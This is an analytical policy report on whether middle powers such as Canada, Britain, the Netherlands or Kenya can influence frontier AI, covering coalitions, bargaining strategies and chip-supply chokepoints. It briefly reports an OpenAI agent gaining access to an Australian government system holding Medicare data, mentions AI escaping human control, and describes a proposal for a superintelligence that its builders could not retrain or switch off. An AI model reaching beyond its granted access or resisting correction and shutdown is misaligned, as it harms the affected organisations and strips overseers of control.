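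Narayan also announced that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had resumed its work on frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had previously blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using such models. In his UN speech, Burnham had described the institute as working "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading labs, but the block had shown that the US government could take away the institute's valuable access.

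### Brazil and India

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was angrier than Burnham. He told the General Assembly that failing to confront the regulation of big technology companies and AI would be unforgivable (*Leia a íntegra do discurso do presidente Lula na Abertura da 81ª*). He accused a handful of "techno-oligarchs" of promoting a race without ethical brakes, in disregard of the UN and its scientific panel on AI. He also said that everyone was hostage to a Security Council paralysed by the great powers' veto.

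Lula did point to critical minerals and rare earths, which Brazil could withhold. He said foreigners who want them must create value in Brazil, transfer technology and supply Brazil's strategic industries. However, he raised these minerals in connection with clean energy, and the industrial benefits he asked for would not make frontier AI safer. He also spoke less than two weeks before a presidential election, when he had good reason to sound strong.

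In February 2026, India became the first country in the Global South to host the international AI summit. The summit drew 250,000 participants, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, and its debates centred on sovereign AI and democratic AI. India called it the AI Impact Summit, whereas Britain had called the first one, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit.

India's aims do not require much influence over American companies. In *Caught in the AI crossfire*, an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, the consultant Guilherme Schneider says that India, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa are developing their own AI strategies to escape "technological vassalage". They are investing in data infrastructure and in models that handle local languages and laws, rather than trying to build the world's most capable model.

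### Four positions

Governments outside the two AI superpowers have taken roughly four positions. Each requires a different degree of belief in national influence.

| Position | What the government wants | Examples | How much influence over frontier AI it must believe it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking access | The best foreign models, or the chance to test them before release | Britain's AI Security Institute | Little, provided that the supplier stays willing |
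| Building sovereign AI | National control over some of the models, computing power or data it relies on | France, India, Saudi Arabia | Little, because most of the work happens at home |
| Seeking global rules | Standards that also cover American and Chinese developers | Burnham's G20 plan, Canada's proposed board, Lula's call for regulation | A lot, at least as part of a group |
| Following one superpower | Protection, investment or technology from Washington or Beijing | Britain's new AI defence partnership with the United States | Little, or only the influence that a close ally has |

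Many governments hold several of these positions at once. Britain has elements of all four, since it also has a sovereign AI programme. Holding several makes sense for a government that doubts there will ever be global rules, but the aims can conflict. For example, a prime minister who needs Washington's permission to test models has a reason to limit criticism of it.

Sovereign AI is the most popular of the four. Dozens of countries have published strategies for it, according to a Chatham House research paper. Macron, speaking about technological dependence, has said there is no such thing as "happy vassalage". Yet many of these strategies rely on foreign support. Britain's plan prompted commitments of more than £14 billion in foreign investment, and Saudi Arabia's ambition to become an AI superpower by 2030 rests partly on deals with the United States. The paper concludes that most countries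 cannot become fully independent, but that they can still gain some control and leverage.

The table leaves out ordinary national law. After an OpenAI agent gained access to a government system containing Medicare statistics, Australia's government said it wanted a law requiring AI companies to report such incidents to the affected organisation and to the national cyber security agency. It hoped to introduce the law by the end of 2026, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). A government can try to pass such a law without believing that it could slow frontier development.

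### How far to believe what officials say

Leaders have reasons to exaggerate their influence. Voters prefer a strong prime minister, and a country that admits to having little influence weakens its bargaining position. Leaders who call on middle powers to unite also need to persuade them that unity would make a difference.

Officials also sometimes have reasons to understate their influence. A minister who does not want to regulate AI companies can say that only the United States could do it, and a government that wants foreign aid for data centres may stress how far behind it is. Governments may therefore have more influence than their officials' speeches suggest.

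Private remarks are probably more candid, but the Ottawa meeting is weak evidence. The people there knew a journalist was in the room. Many of them also favoured a middle-power coalition, and the claim that Canada could achieve nothing alone supports the case for one. The speaker was a policy adviser, who may not have known what Carney's cabinet thought.

What governments pay for is better evidence of their beliefs than what they say. Canada's retaliatory tariffs and Britain's testing institute cost money, while a sentence in a UN speech costs almost nothing. By this standard, middle powers seem confident that they can protect themselves and learn about frontier AI. There is less evidence that they believe they can change its course, because so far they have mostly made proposals for doing so.

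### An outside view from foreign policy experts

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked foreign policy experts to predict the state of AI in 2035 and collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026 (Brandt and Segal, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*). More than 80% of the experts expected the coherence of AI governance to score below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant common rules with enforcement. The median was 29.

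The largest group of experts, though not a majority, thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement among many countries. CFR wrote in its summary that such a deal would leave most of the world "on the sidelines". The experts also saw the EU as an important driver of global governance, so they did not think every other government was irrelevant.

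They were divided on whether the two superpowers would keep their lead. 46% expected two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. If the 54% are right, many middle powers could have their own frontier AI within a decade. That would reduce their dependence, but it would also make common rules harder to agree on, since more governments and companies would have to accept them.

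The experts had less hope for poorer countries. According to CFR, 64% said the Global South would benefit meaningfully only if AI development shifted towards systems that need much less data, energy and computing power. Few thought new alliances or clever politics would be enough. On this view, officials in poor countries would be right to doubt how much diplomacy can do.

The survey's main weakness is its narrow sample. CFR recruited respondents from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Of the 232 people who gave details about themselves, 84% were in North America. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South and Southeast Asia each made up under 1%, or at most two people. The results therefore reflect how a mostly North American group sees the rest of the world, and officials in Nairobi or Brasília may not agree. The survey also ended before the hacking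 incidents of July made AI risk an urgent subject for many governments.

### How many countries take part

In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a panel set up by the Secretary-General, examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, about three-fifths of the UN's members, took part in none. Most of those 118 were in the Global South.

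Both numbers partly reflect the rules on who may join. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have taken part in all seven. Another was the G20's set of AI principles. Kenya belongs to neither group, so it could not have joined either initiative, however interested its government was.

The 2024 count is also out of date. Since then, India has hosted its summit, and the UN held a Global Dialogue on AI, open to all UN members, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. In September, 20 countries and the EU signed the joint appeal on frontier AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). More governments now have a chance to take part, but these events differ too much to show a trend.

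Membership is a crude measure of participation, because a government that signs a declaration and does nothing more counts as much as one that sends a team of engineers to every meeting.

### Why governments stay away

A government may be absent for at least four reasons: it thinks taking part is pointless, it lacks the staff and money, it was not invited, or it cares more about something else.

Exclusion explains some of the 2024 figures, because several initiatives had closed memberships. Testers outside the United States were also excluded in 2026, when they lost access to frontier models. Britain's institute stopped testing because it lost that access, not because it had become pessimistic.

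Lack of staff and money plausibly explains why many poor countries do not take part. A small foreign ministry may have one diplomat in Geneva who covers trade, health and human rights as well as AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that dependence on American and Chinese technology limits other countries' ability to shape standards, and lists limited technical capacity among the problems. But money cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenya signed the September appeal and Britain did not, even though Britain is far richer and has one of the best-known AI testing institutes.

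Britain's absence looks more like a difference in strategy. Burnham welcomed Norway's proposal in his UN speech and said his G20 plan would bring such initiatives together. He may also have wanted to avoid annoying Trump before asking for his support. Poorer countries may have other priorities. Where most people have never heard of AI, as Gallup found in Malawi, a minister has little reason to spend scarce diplomatic time on the risks of systems that don't exist yet.

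Pessimism is the hardest cause to observe, because a government that expects nothing from a summit rarely says so. One way to detect it would be to remove the other obstacles. If rich countries paid for travel and training and opened their meetings to everyone, governments that had lacked money or an invitation should attend, while those that thought the talks were pointless would still stay away or send only a local diplomat. The UN's Global Dialogue removed the membership barrier, so comparing which governments sent specialists to Geneva would be a useful start.

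### Whether pessimism makes governments weaker

A government that thinks it has no power over AI may decide not to hire people who understand the technology, and that decision would help make it powerless. If a company later offered early access to a model, or the G7 needed someone to run a testing board, that government would have nobody qualified to take part.

Britain set up a testing institute whose expertise gave American companies a reason to share their models. This suggests that a government's confidence can help it gain influence. But Britain already had leading AI researchers and a close alliance with Washington, so its confidence may have come from these advantages. Canada shows that a confident government can still be slow to act. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives argues that middle powers already have legal tools for regulating AI but lack the political will to use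 them.

There is also evidence that a sense of weakness can push governments to act. Fear of dependence is a main reason dozens of countries have sovereign AI strategies, and the Ottawa adviser, who thought Canada had little influence, gave that as a reason to build a coalition. However, these examples come from governments and advisers who responded. A ministry that gave up would not publish a strategy or send anyone to Ottawa, so it would be missing from this evidence.

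In the poorest countries, pessimism may result from a lack of expertise. A Kenyan official who thinks Kenya could not test a frontier model may think so because the country has too few engineers to do it. If so, training more engineers would probably raise Kenyan officials' confidence more than speeches about the strength of middle powers would.

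## Arguments for and against middle-power leverage

Writers on AI policy disagree about whether countries such as Canada or South Korea could make frontier AI safer, partly because they have different aims in mind. A government might want to stop or slow frontier development, have models tested before release, get access to the best models, protect its own population, or help the United States and China reach an agreement. It would have to change decisions in Washington and Beijing to stop development, but it can protect its hospitals against cyberattacks without another country's permission.

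The arguments below are about whether these countries really are powerless. They say little about how their citizens feel.

### The case against trying

In his January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should give up trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He addresses AI safety advocates, meaning the funders, researchers and campaigners who work on catastrophic risks. His reasons are that middle powers cannot change frontier development, that trying to change it damages advocates' credibility, and that advocates would do more good by working on how AI is used at home.

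Leicht bases his claim that middle powers cannot change AI development mainly on past attempts. He thinks the safety chapter of the code accompanying the EU's AI Act is well designed, but he expects any American company that finds a rule too burdensome to ask the US government for help. Campaigners have asked the UN to adopt "red lines" that AI must never cross, and he suspects that most powerful decision-makers have not heard of them. He thinks that foreign rules change American products most easily when few politicians are paying attention, and that AI is now too prominent for that.

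Leicht discusses a plan by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. As he describes it, middle powers would threaten to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He praises the organisations for being honest about what success would take, but thinks governments would never accept the plan because they would have no way to back out and each would gain by deserting the others.

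The best objection to this premise is an exception that Leicht himself makes for countries with important positions in the chip supply chain. He says they have "real leverage", although using it would be "economically suicidal". So these countries could affect frontier development, but he thinks they would refuse to accept the economic damage. How much damage a government would accept depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. A cabinet that believed Jacob Coxon's warning might prefer a deep recession to a serious chance of extinction. Leicht replies that nobody has had much success persuading governments to make extinction risk their main national priority. He wrote that before the hacking incidents of July, but in September leaders still mostly proposed new boards and shared standards, which would do far less economic damage than a chip embargo.

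The premise about credibility concerns two audiences. In the United States, opponents accuse safety advocates of wanting to import European regulation. In middle powers, officials may think the same advocates would spend national resources on a global mission. For example, Leicht says that many advocates hesitated to support European data centres and frontier models because they feared adding another competitor to the race.

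Leicht offers no polling for this, and voters may disagree, since most Britons in Stone's survey wanted stronger laws. He could answer that ministers are the ones who decide whom to consult and who lose patience. But losing ministers' patience mainly hurts campaigners. A government that demands tests has more to fear from American tariffs than from a bad reputation among policy advisers.

His third premise is that people and money are scarce. He would have advocates work on defences against misuse, because criminals will see the rich populations of middle powers as targets. He would also have them work on the economy. If AI companies took over much of the work that people now do, the US government could tax the companies and redistribute the money, but in other countries the income would go abroad.

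This is good advice for many risks, but it does not help much with the worst one, an AI system that escapes human control and could act anywhere. Better cyber defences in Norway would not protect Norwegians from such a system. Leicht answers that a country has to become strong before it can influence development at all, so work on national strategy may eventually lead to influence.

The two kinds of work also compete less than he suggests. Engineers who test AI for hospitals learn skills they could use to test a frontier model. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million, covers both building leverage and using it to make AI safer. Leicht and Yoshua Bengio are among its advisers.

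### The case for bargaining

An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, starts from an even bleaker forecast than Leicht's. In this scenario, American companies develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the United States ends up producing, say, 99% of the world's output. The essay's author, who lives in Britain, thinks allies still have bargaining power before then, because nobody knows whether the United States or China will develop superintelligence first, and the United States needs its allies' chips, diplomatic support and armed forces to beat China.

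Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* partly supports this premise. It describes middle powers and emerging economies as increasingly crucial partners, customers and suppliers, and says that the United States has a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads.

The Forethought author wants allies to demand frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. To get these terms, the allies could host data centres, buy shares in AI companies, and use AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive. They could also threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

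That threat is the weakest part of the plan. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for protection against China and North Korea, so Washington may doubt that they would carry it out. The author admits that the idea is far outside what politicians would now consider. It could also backfire. In a June 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, the host, Tom Reed, mentioned a Wired report that the US government had restricted Anthropic's Fable model partly because Anthropic had given access to its Mythos model to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials alleged had ties to China. If so, suspected ties to China contributed to foreign customers losing access.

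The opinion piece in Hindustan Times suggests that allies could bargain by threatening instead to switch to open-weight models, which would alarm Washington less. But this threat works only if those models are nearly as good as the best American ones.

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that access to frontier models is the most important thing for a middle power to secure. He proposes "compute-for-access", in which a country helps an AI company build a large data centre, ideally with a gigawatt of capacity within two years, and the company promises to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. He would rather countries sign with companies than with the US government, which brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain. A company with billions invested abroad would also have a reason to lobby Washington against cutting off access.

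Companies can break promises too. Leicht notes that OpenAI went back on its data-centre plans in Britain, citing copyright and energy prices. He also says data centres would mainly secure ordinary commercial access. To get access to models that the US government treats as a security matter, allies would need to meet shared security standards.

Bargaining of this kind does little to slow AI down, and may speed it up, because the host country gives developers more computing power. A country cannot supply chips in return for access and also withhold them to force a pause. The Forethought author still wants allies to demand a pause if the United States nears total dominance, but expects that the United States may refuse. In that case, the author wants them to demand that superintelligence be built to refuse to help crush other countries. This would bind the United States only if Americans could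 not retrain the system, switch it off or destroy its data centres. The author acknowledges that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, which Americans might consider insane.

### Pooling resources

Brookings also wants middle powers to act together, but argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their position in the chip supply chain to apply pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. They should instead share whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, while each keeps control over how it uses AI. This approach, which Brookings calls "modular sovereignty", would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and other critical systems, where a buyer may care more about who controls the technology than about its price.

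Even this modest plan might be too expensive. Brookings estimates that it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. A frontier model would cost even more relative to what it might earn. Leicht estimates that a competitive joint project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He thinks the richer democracies could afford it together, but doubts that any finance ministry would pay for a project with no clear customers.

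The United States might also object. The EU, Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which says that membership cannot be combined with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a club of American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

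Brookings proposes redirecting existing government spending to address the shortage of money. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works each year. If they committed some of that money to suppliers from the coalition, the suppliers could borrow against the promised income, much as early orders helped to finance Airbus. Members that stopped contributing would lose access to shared computing power and models, and major decisions would need a supermajority, so that one government could not block them. These rules address Leicht's worry about desertion better than the sabotage plan does, because members would benefit from staying, but they do nothing to stop American retaliation.

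Europe's record gives some reason to doubt middle-power leverage. Gaia-X, a project to build shared European cloud infrastructure, had little capital, and no single organisation was responsible for a product. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) favours small groups of countries that trust each other and have complementary strengths.

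*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that other countries must choose between depending on American or Chinese AI systems and being weaker without them, but that they could challenge the two leaders by pooling their resources. If they succeeded, they would be less vulnerable to losing access to those systems, but a slowdown in AI development would be harder to agree on.

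### Four strategies for one country

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies, three of which a country can pursue without a coalition.

| Strategy | What the country does | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes hard to replace in one part of the AI supply chain | The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML | It has to invest heavily and guess correctly which technology will matter |
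| Align | Commits to one superpower in return for access | The United Arab Emirates | It has little protection if the superpower changes its mind |
| Share | Pools money, rules and bargaining power with others | The EU | Members have to trust each other and enforce discipline |
| Hedge | Mixes suppliers and builds its own systems where independence matters most | Japan | It needs great technical skill and may arouse suspicion on all sides |

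Winter-Levy and his co-authors support specialising. They consider four futures that differ in how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. They conclude that a position at a chokepoint is valuable in almost all of them. It is most valuable when progress is fast and the gap is large, because the United States then has the motive and the means to restrict access.

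Experts disagree about how much aligned countries can get from the United States. Chatham House presents the United Arab Emirates as having negotiated from strength, using its money, energy and location to obtain data centres and advanced models. Leicht says that the Emirates were not in a position to ask for much, since it was already hard to persuade the US government to let them have the chips. Chatham House and Leicht agree that the country remains dependent on the United States.

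One objection to all four strategies is that most countries cannot use them well. Kenya has neither an equivalent of ASML nor the Emirates' wealth. According to Chatham House, hedging works best for technically advanced countries such as Singapore and Japan. Sharing is the most realistic option for poorer countries, if richer ones include them. Open-weight models also help, because a government can adapt them to local languages without relying on a single supplier.

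Chatham House also answers a narrower question than Leicht. Its four strategies are meant to give a country more control over the AI it uses, and a country could carry out any of them perfectly without making a model developed in California safer.

### Brokers between rivals

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that middle powers can gain influence because nobody fully understands how large AI models work. Even the developers cannot explain much of a model's behaviour, so the United States and China cannot reliably verify each other's claims about their systems and have to depend on audits, certificates and disclosure rules. A technically capable country that both sides trust could run these.

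Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India. South Korea puts off choosing between the United States and China for as long as it can. It is an American ally, but more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. After the United States restricted chip exports to China, South Korea obtained waivers that let its companies keep using American equipment in their Chinese factories. Singapore works with each power on particular tasks and offers certification schemes that others can adopt. India tries to change what governments discuss, and when it hosted the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

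These cases show that countries between the two superpowers can win exceptions and influence the wording of agreements, but none shows a middle power making frontier AI safer. The South Korean waivers protected South Korean factories, and in 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. Tran acknowledges that the arrangement is fragile and does not claim a full causal theory.

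A broker also needs access to the systems it is supposed to check. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a government that expects advanced AI to bring military victory will try to keep its best systems away from third parties. Washington earlier decided to block foreign testing bodies from frontier models, which shows how easily this can happen.

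The United States and China can also talk without a broker. Besides their incident channel, they have a formal AI dialogue, which Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) discusses. But neither side can confirm through talks alone that the other has stopped training a model. If the two governments ever agreed to stop, each would probably distrust the other's inspectors, but both might accept engineers from Singapore or Switzerland. Brokers may therefore be more useful for enforcing an agreement than for reaching one.

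Staying on good terms with both powers can make sense even for a country that never becomes a broker. Hass (2025) argues that Southeast Asian countries will find balancing uncomfortable but that aligning exclusively with one power would be more dangerous.

### Which aims are realistic

The arguments for leverage are much stronger for some aims than for others.

| Aim | Who has to cooperate | What a middle power can offer or withhold | How strong the case is |
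|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or slow frontier development | The United States and China, or their companies | Chips and the equipment to make them | Weak, except for a few suppliers willing to accept enormous losses |
| Require tests before release | AI companies, and a US government that does not retaliate | Entry to its market, skilled testers | Moderate for a large market or a group |
| Obtain access | One supplier and its government | Data centres, specialised products, security cooperation | Fairly strong for commercial models, weaker for restricted ones |
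| Protect its own population | Mostly its own ministries and companies | Domestic laws and spending | Strong against crime and accidents, weak against a global catastrophe |
| Help the superpowers agree | Both superpowers | Neutral inspectors, technical expertise | Uncertain, because both have to want an agreement first |

Requiring tests is partly a way to influence how AI models are developed. Leicht points out that companies rarely find it practical to build a separate product for one market. If the EU demanded a safety feature and OpenAI wanted to keep its European customers, OpenAI might have to change how it trained the model for everyone. That makes testing rules more valuable to a worried government and gives the United States more reason to resist them.

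### When one country's decision matters

Suppose ten middle powers, including Canada, are considering a joint demand for tests before release, and the demand will succeed if at least seven join. Canada's decision changes the outcome only if exactly six of the other nine join. With five or fewer, the demand fails even if Canada joins, and with seven or more, it succeeds without Canada.

If each of the other nine joins with probability *p*, the chance that exactly six do so is

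84 × *p*⁶ × (1 − *p*)³

There are 84 ways to choose which six of the nine join. The rest of the formula is the probability that a particular six join and the other three stay out.

- If *p* is 0.6, the chance is 84 × 0.046656 × 0.064, or about 25%.
- If *p* is 0.3, the chance is 84 × 0.000729 × 0.343, or about 2%.

Halving each country's probability of joining makes Canada's decision about twelve times less likely to matter. If joining would cost Canada a tenth of what success would be worth to it, perhaps through American tariffs, Canada should join if its chance of being decisive is above 10%. It would therefore join if it thought each of the others had a 0.6 chance of joining, but not if it thought the chance was 0.3.

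If all ten governments believe the chance of success is 0.3, and all have the same amount to lose, all ten will stay out and the demand will fail. Each will then conclude that it was right about the others, although their shared pessimism caused the failure and they could have succeeded if seven had joined.

A government can also stay out because it is too confident that others will join. If *p* is 0.9, Canada has only about a 4% chance of being decisive, because the others will probably succeed without it. One solution to both problems is an agreement that takes effect only once seven countries have signed. A government could then sign without taking on obligations for a coalition that never forms, although the United States might still punish it for signing.

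The calculation assumes that governments decide independently, but they watch each other. An American threat might frighten several of them at once, and if Germany signed, others might follow. If the other nine always acted together, Canada would never be decisive. The calculation also treats countries as equals, although losing the Netherlands would weaken a coalition's leverage over chips far more than losing Canada. Finally, it assumes a sharp threshold, but six countries might get tests for some models, and eight might get better terms than seven.

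Its biggest assumption is that seven countries would be enough. Suppose a coalition of seven had only a 40% chance of getting its way, and a smaller one had no chance. Canada's 25% chance of being decisive would then give it a 10% chance of changing the result, which would barely justify joining. If even all ten countries together had no leverage, Canada would be right to stay out whatever the others did.

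A Canadian minister who thinks no other country will join might change her mind when six others sign. More signatures will not address her objection if she thinks that even ten countries together could not change US policy. She is more likely to be right about a demand to stop frontier development than about a demand for tests.

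## Chips, memory and energy: what other countries supply and whether they could withhold it

AI companies in California depend on machines, chips and materials from a few allied countries. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea or Japan stopped exporting these, frontier AI development would eventually slow, so these countries have leverage that Kenya lacks. But each would lose a great deal by withholding supplies, and the United States could retaliate, so they have less leverage than their market shares suggest.

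### From lithography machine to data centre

An AI chip usually starts as a design by an American company such as Nvidia. A factory then uses light to print the design onto a silicon wafer, a process called lithography. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres, while the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine in the world, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute. ASML also dominates the market for immersion DUV machines, where its main rival is Nikon of Japan.

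ASML sells few of its machines to Americans. Its *Strategic report* for 2025 lists 29.1% of sales as going to customers in China, 25.5% to Taiwan and 25.0% to South Korea, which leaves about a fifth for the United States and everyone else. To put pressure on OpenAI, the Dutch government would therefore have to stop deliveries to Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies would suffer first.

In Taiwan, TSMC uses these machines to make almost every leading AI chip. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but a chip designer cannot simply move its orders to them, because their production processes differ from TSMC's and they would need enough spare capacity.

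An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. The Korean companies in turn depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. South Korea accounted for 45% of ASML's revenue from machines in the first quarter of 2026, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

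Japan supplies many of the materials and tools that chip factories use. The best known are photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that hold the printed pattern. The finished chips go to data centres, which need land and a lot of electricity. Most are in the United States, but the Gulf states and the Nordic countries attract some with cheap power.

| Supplier | What it provides | Alternatives today | Time to replace it |
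|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines | None | Probably more than a decade |
| Taiwan | Almost all leading AI chips | Samsung and Intel | Probably several years |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Micron | Probably several years |
| Japan | Photoresists, other materials and tools | Depends on the product | From months to many years |
| Gulf and Nordic countries | Data-centre sites and electricity | Many other countries | The time it takes to build a data centre, often one or two years |

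Most of these times are rough estimates, but the one for the Netherlands has better support. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV appeared in 2019, according to Daily Sabah. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to predict that China will make EUV machines on a commercial scale in the late 2030s.

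Others are more optimistic about China. A team in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, but the machine has not yet produced a working chip. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reports that Beijing is aiming for chips by 2028, while people familiar with the project think 2030 is more realistic. South Korean experts doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up announced an EUV light source of just over 15 watts, but a commercial machine needs about 500.

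The United States might replace ASML sooner than China could, because ASML already makes its light sources in California. But an American competitor would still need mirrors good enough for EUV, which only the German company Zeiss makes.

### How soon a cut-off would hurt

Even when a supplier is hard to replace, withholding its products can take a long time to cause harm. If ASML stopped delivering machines tomorrow, TSMC could keep making chips with the ones it has, but it could not expand. AI companies might not feel the effect for a year or more.

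Refusing to service ASML's machines would work faster. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that Chinese factories without ASML's maintenance would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months. TSMC's factories would presumably have similar trouble.

Taiwan could act even faster by stopping exports of finished chips. But the chips already in American data centres would keep running, so OpenAI could still train its next model on them. An embargo would mostly prevent AI companies from adding computing power. That would matter if future systems need far more computing power, but an embargo would offer little protection if today's computers are enough to train a dangerous model.

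### Why owning a chokepoint is not enough

Dylan argues that a middle power has leverage only if others cannot easily replace its product, a cut-off would hurt the stronger country more than the middle power, and the middle power could survive the stronger country's response. By this test, ASML gives the Netherlands much less leverage than its monopoly suggests.

ASML depends on American suppliers. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, gets their light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, and also manufactures in Connecticut. If the Dutch government stopped exports of EUV machines, Washington could stop exports of the light sources, and nobody would get any machines.

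Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the US government can also control the export of a foreign product if American technology or software helped to make it. If the Netherlands imposed an embargo, the rule would let Washington punish it by blocking ASML's sales to other customers. The rule would not end the embargo, because it cannot force ASML to sell a machine to anyone.

Germany has a similar hold over ASML, although lists of AI chokepoints often leave Germany out. ASML tells its investors that it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business if its German supplier Zeiss ended their relationship. The Netherlands would therefore find an embargo easier to maintain with German support, and Germany could start one by itself.

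The companies would object too. Taiwan and South Korea together provided just over half of ASML's sales in 2025, and its two largest customers provided 38%. Losing these sales would also hurt the wider Dutch economy, because ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. European customers could not make up for the loss, because less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue came from Europe (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*).

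Casteels adds that each EU country decides on its own export controls. Washington can therefore put pressure on the Dutch government without facing the whole EU. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, explained to parliament in May 2026 that officials judge each export licence application on its merits, under an EU regulation that treats all countries alike, and that national security is the deciding consideration (*Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*, Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026). A minister who wanted to withhold machines until the United States adopted AI safety rules would have to argue that frontier AI threatens Dutch security. The hacking incidents of July make that argument easier, but using the law this way would be new.

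Taiwan could do the most immediate damage to American AI companies by stopping chip exports. But like Japan and South Korea, it relies on American military protection, and it has the most to fear from losing that protection. It might therefore hesitate to stop exports even if its government were very worried about AI.

### The Dutch limits on sales to China

The Netherlands has restricted ASML's exports several times, but always under American pressure. In 2019 the US government persuaded the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, not to renew the licences for EUV exports to China. ASML had not yet shipped any EUV machines there, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*.

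The Americans next turned to the older DUV technology. In October 2022 they restricted their own exports of chipmaking equipment to China and asked their allies to do the same. President Biden raised the matter with Rutte in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal that month. In June the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's best immersion DUV machines.

In October 2023 the United States extended its own export controls to some of ASML's less advanced machines. It normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but it applied the controls to these machines if they contained any. After the Netherlands adopted matching limits in September 2024, the American rule no longer applied to these machines.

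Dylan interviewed former senior Dutch and American officials to find out whether ASML had given the Dutch any bargaining power. There is some evidence that it had. The Americans restricted their own companies first, and a US official publicly described this as a "down payment" to win allied support. ASML also kept shipping to China for months after the deal, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

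But the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some of ASML's licences soon after the Americans objected to the shipments. None of the former US officials said that fear of Dutch retaliation had stopped them from using the Foreign Direct Product Rule. They held back mainly because Biden wanted good relations with allies, and several now thought they should have been tougher. A president who cares less about allies would have less reason to hold back.

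These interviews are good evidence that the Dutch could not easily resist an American demand, but weaker evidence about what the Dutch could get by making their own demands, because they did not threaten to cut off supplies to the United States or its other allies. Former officials may also prefer not to admit that a much smaller country worried them.

Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues, by contrast, that the United States does not control the most important lever in its contest with China, and that the Netherlands has given up billions of dollars in sales out of loyalty to an increasingly unreliable partner. This is partly right. Washington preferred to have the Netherlands' agreement, and some US officials feared that forcing the issue would lead allies to stop using American parts. But the United States could impose the controls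 without Dutch consent, and the Netherlands had no comparable way to stop it.

#### How China adapted

The restrictions have held China back. Its most advanced domestically made processor of late 2025 performed about as well as a three-year-old flagship Android phone, according to an analysis that Kwang and Lee cite in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* In mid-2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that one of its EUV machines may have reached China. ASML denied this and said it could account for every machine it had installed.

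China responded partly by buying as much as it could before the rules tightened. Its share of ASML's sales rose again in 2024, to 36.1%, before falling in 2025. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A new sales ban would therefore take a long time to affect them.

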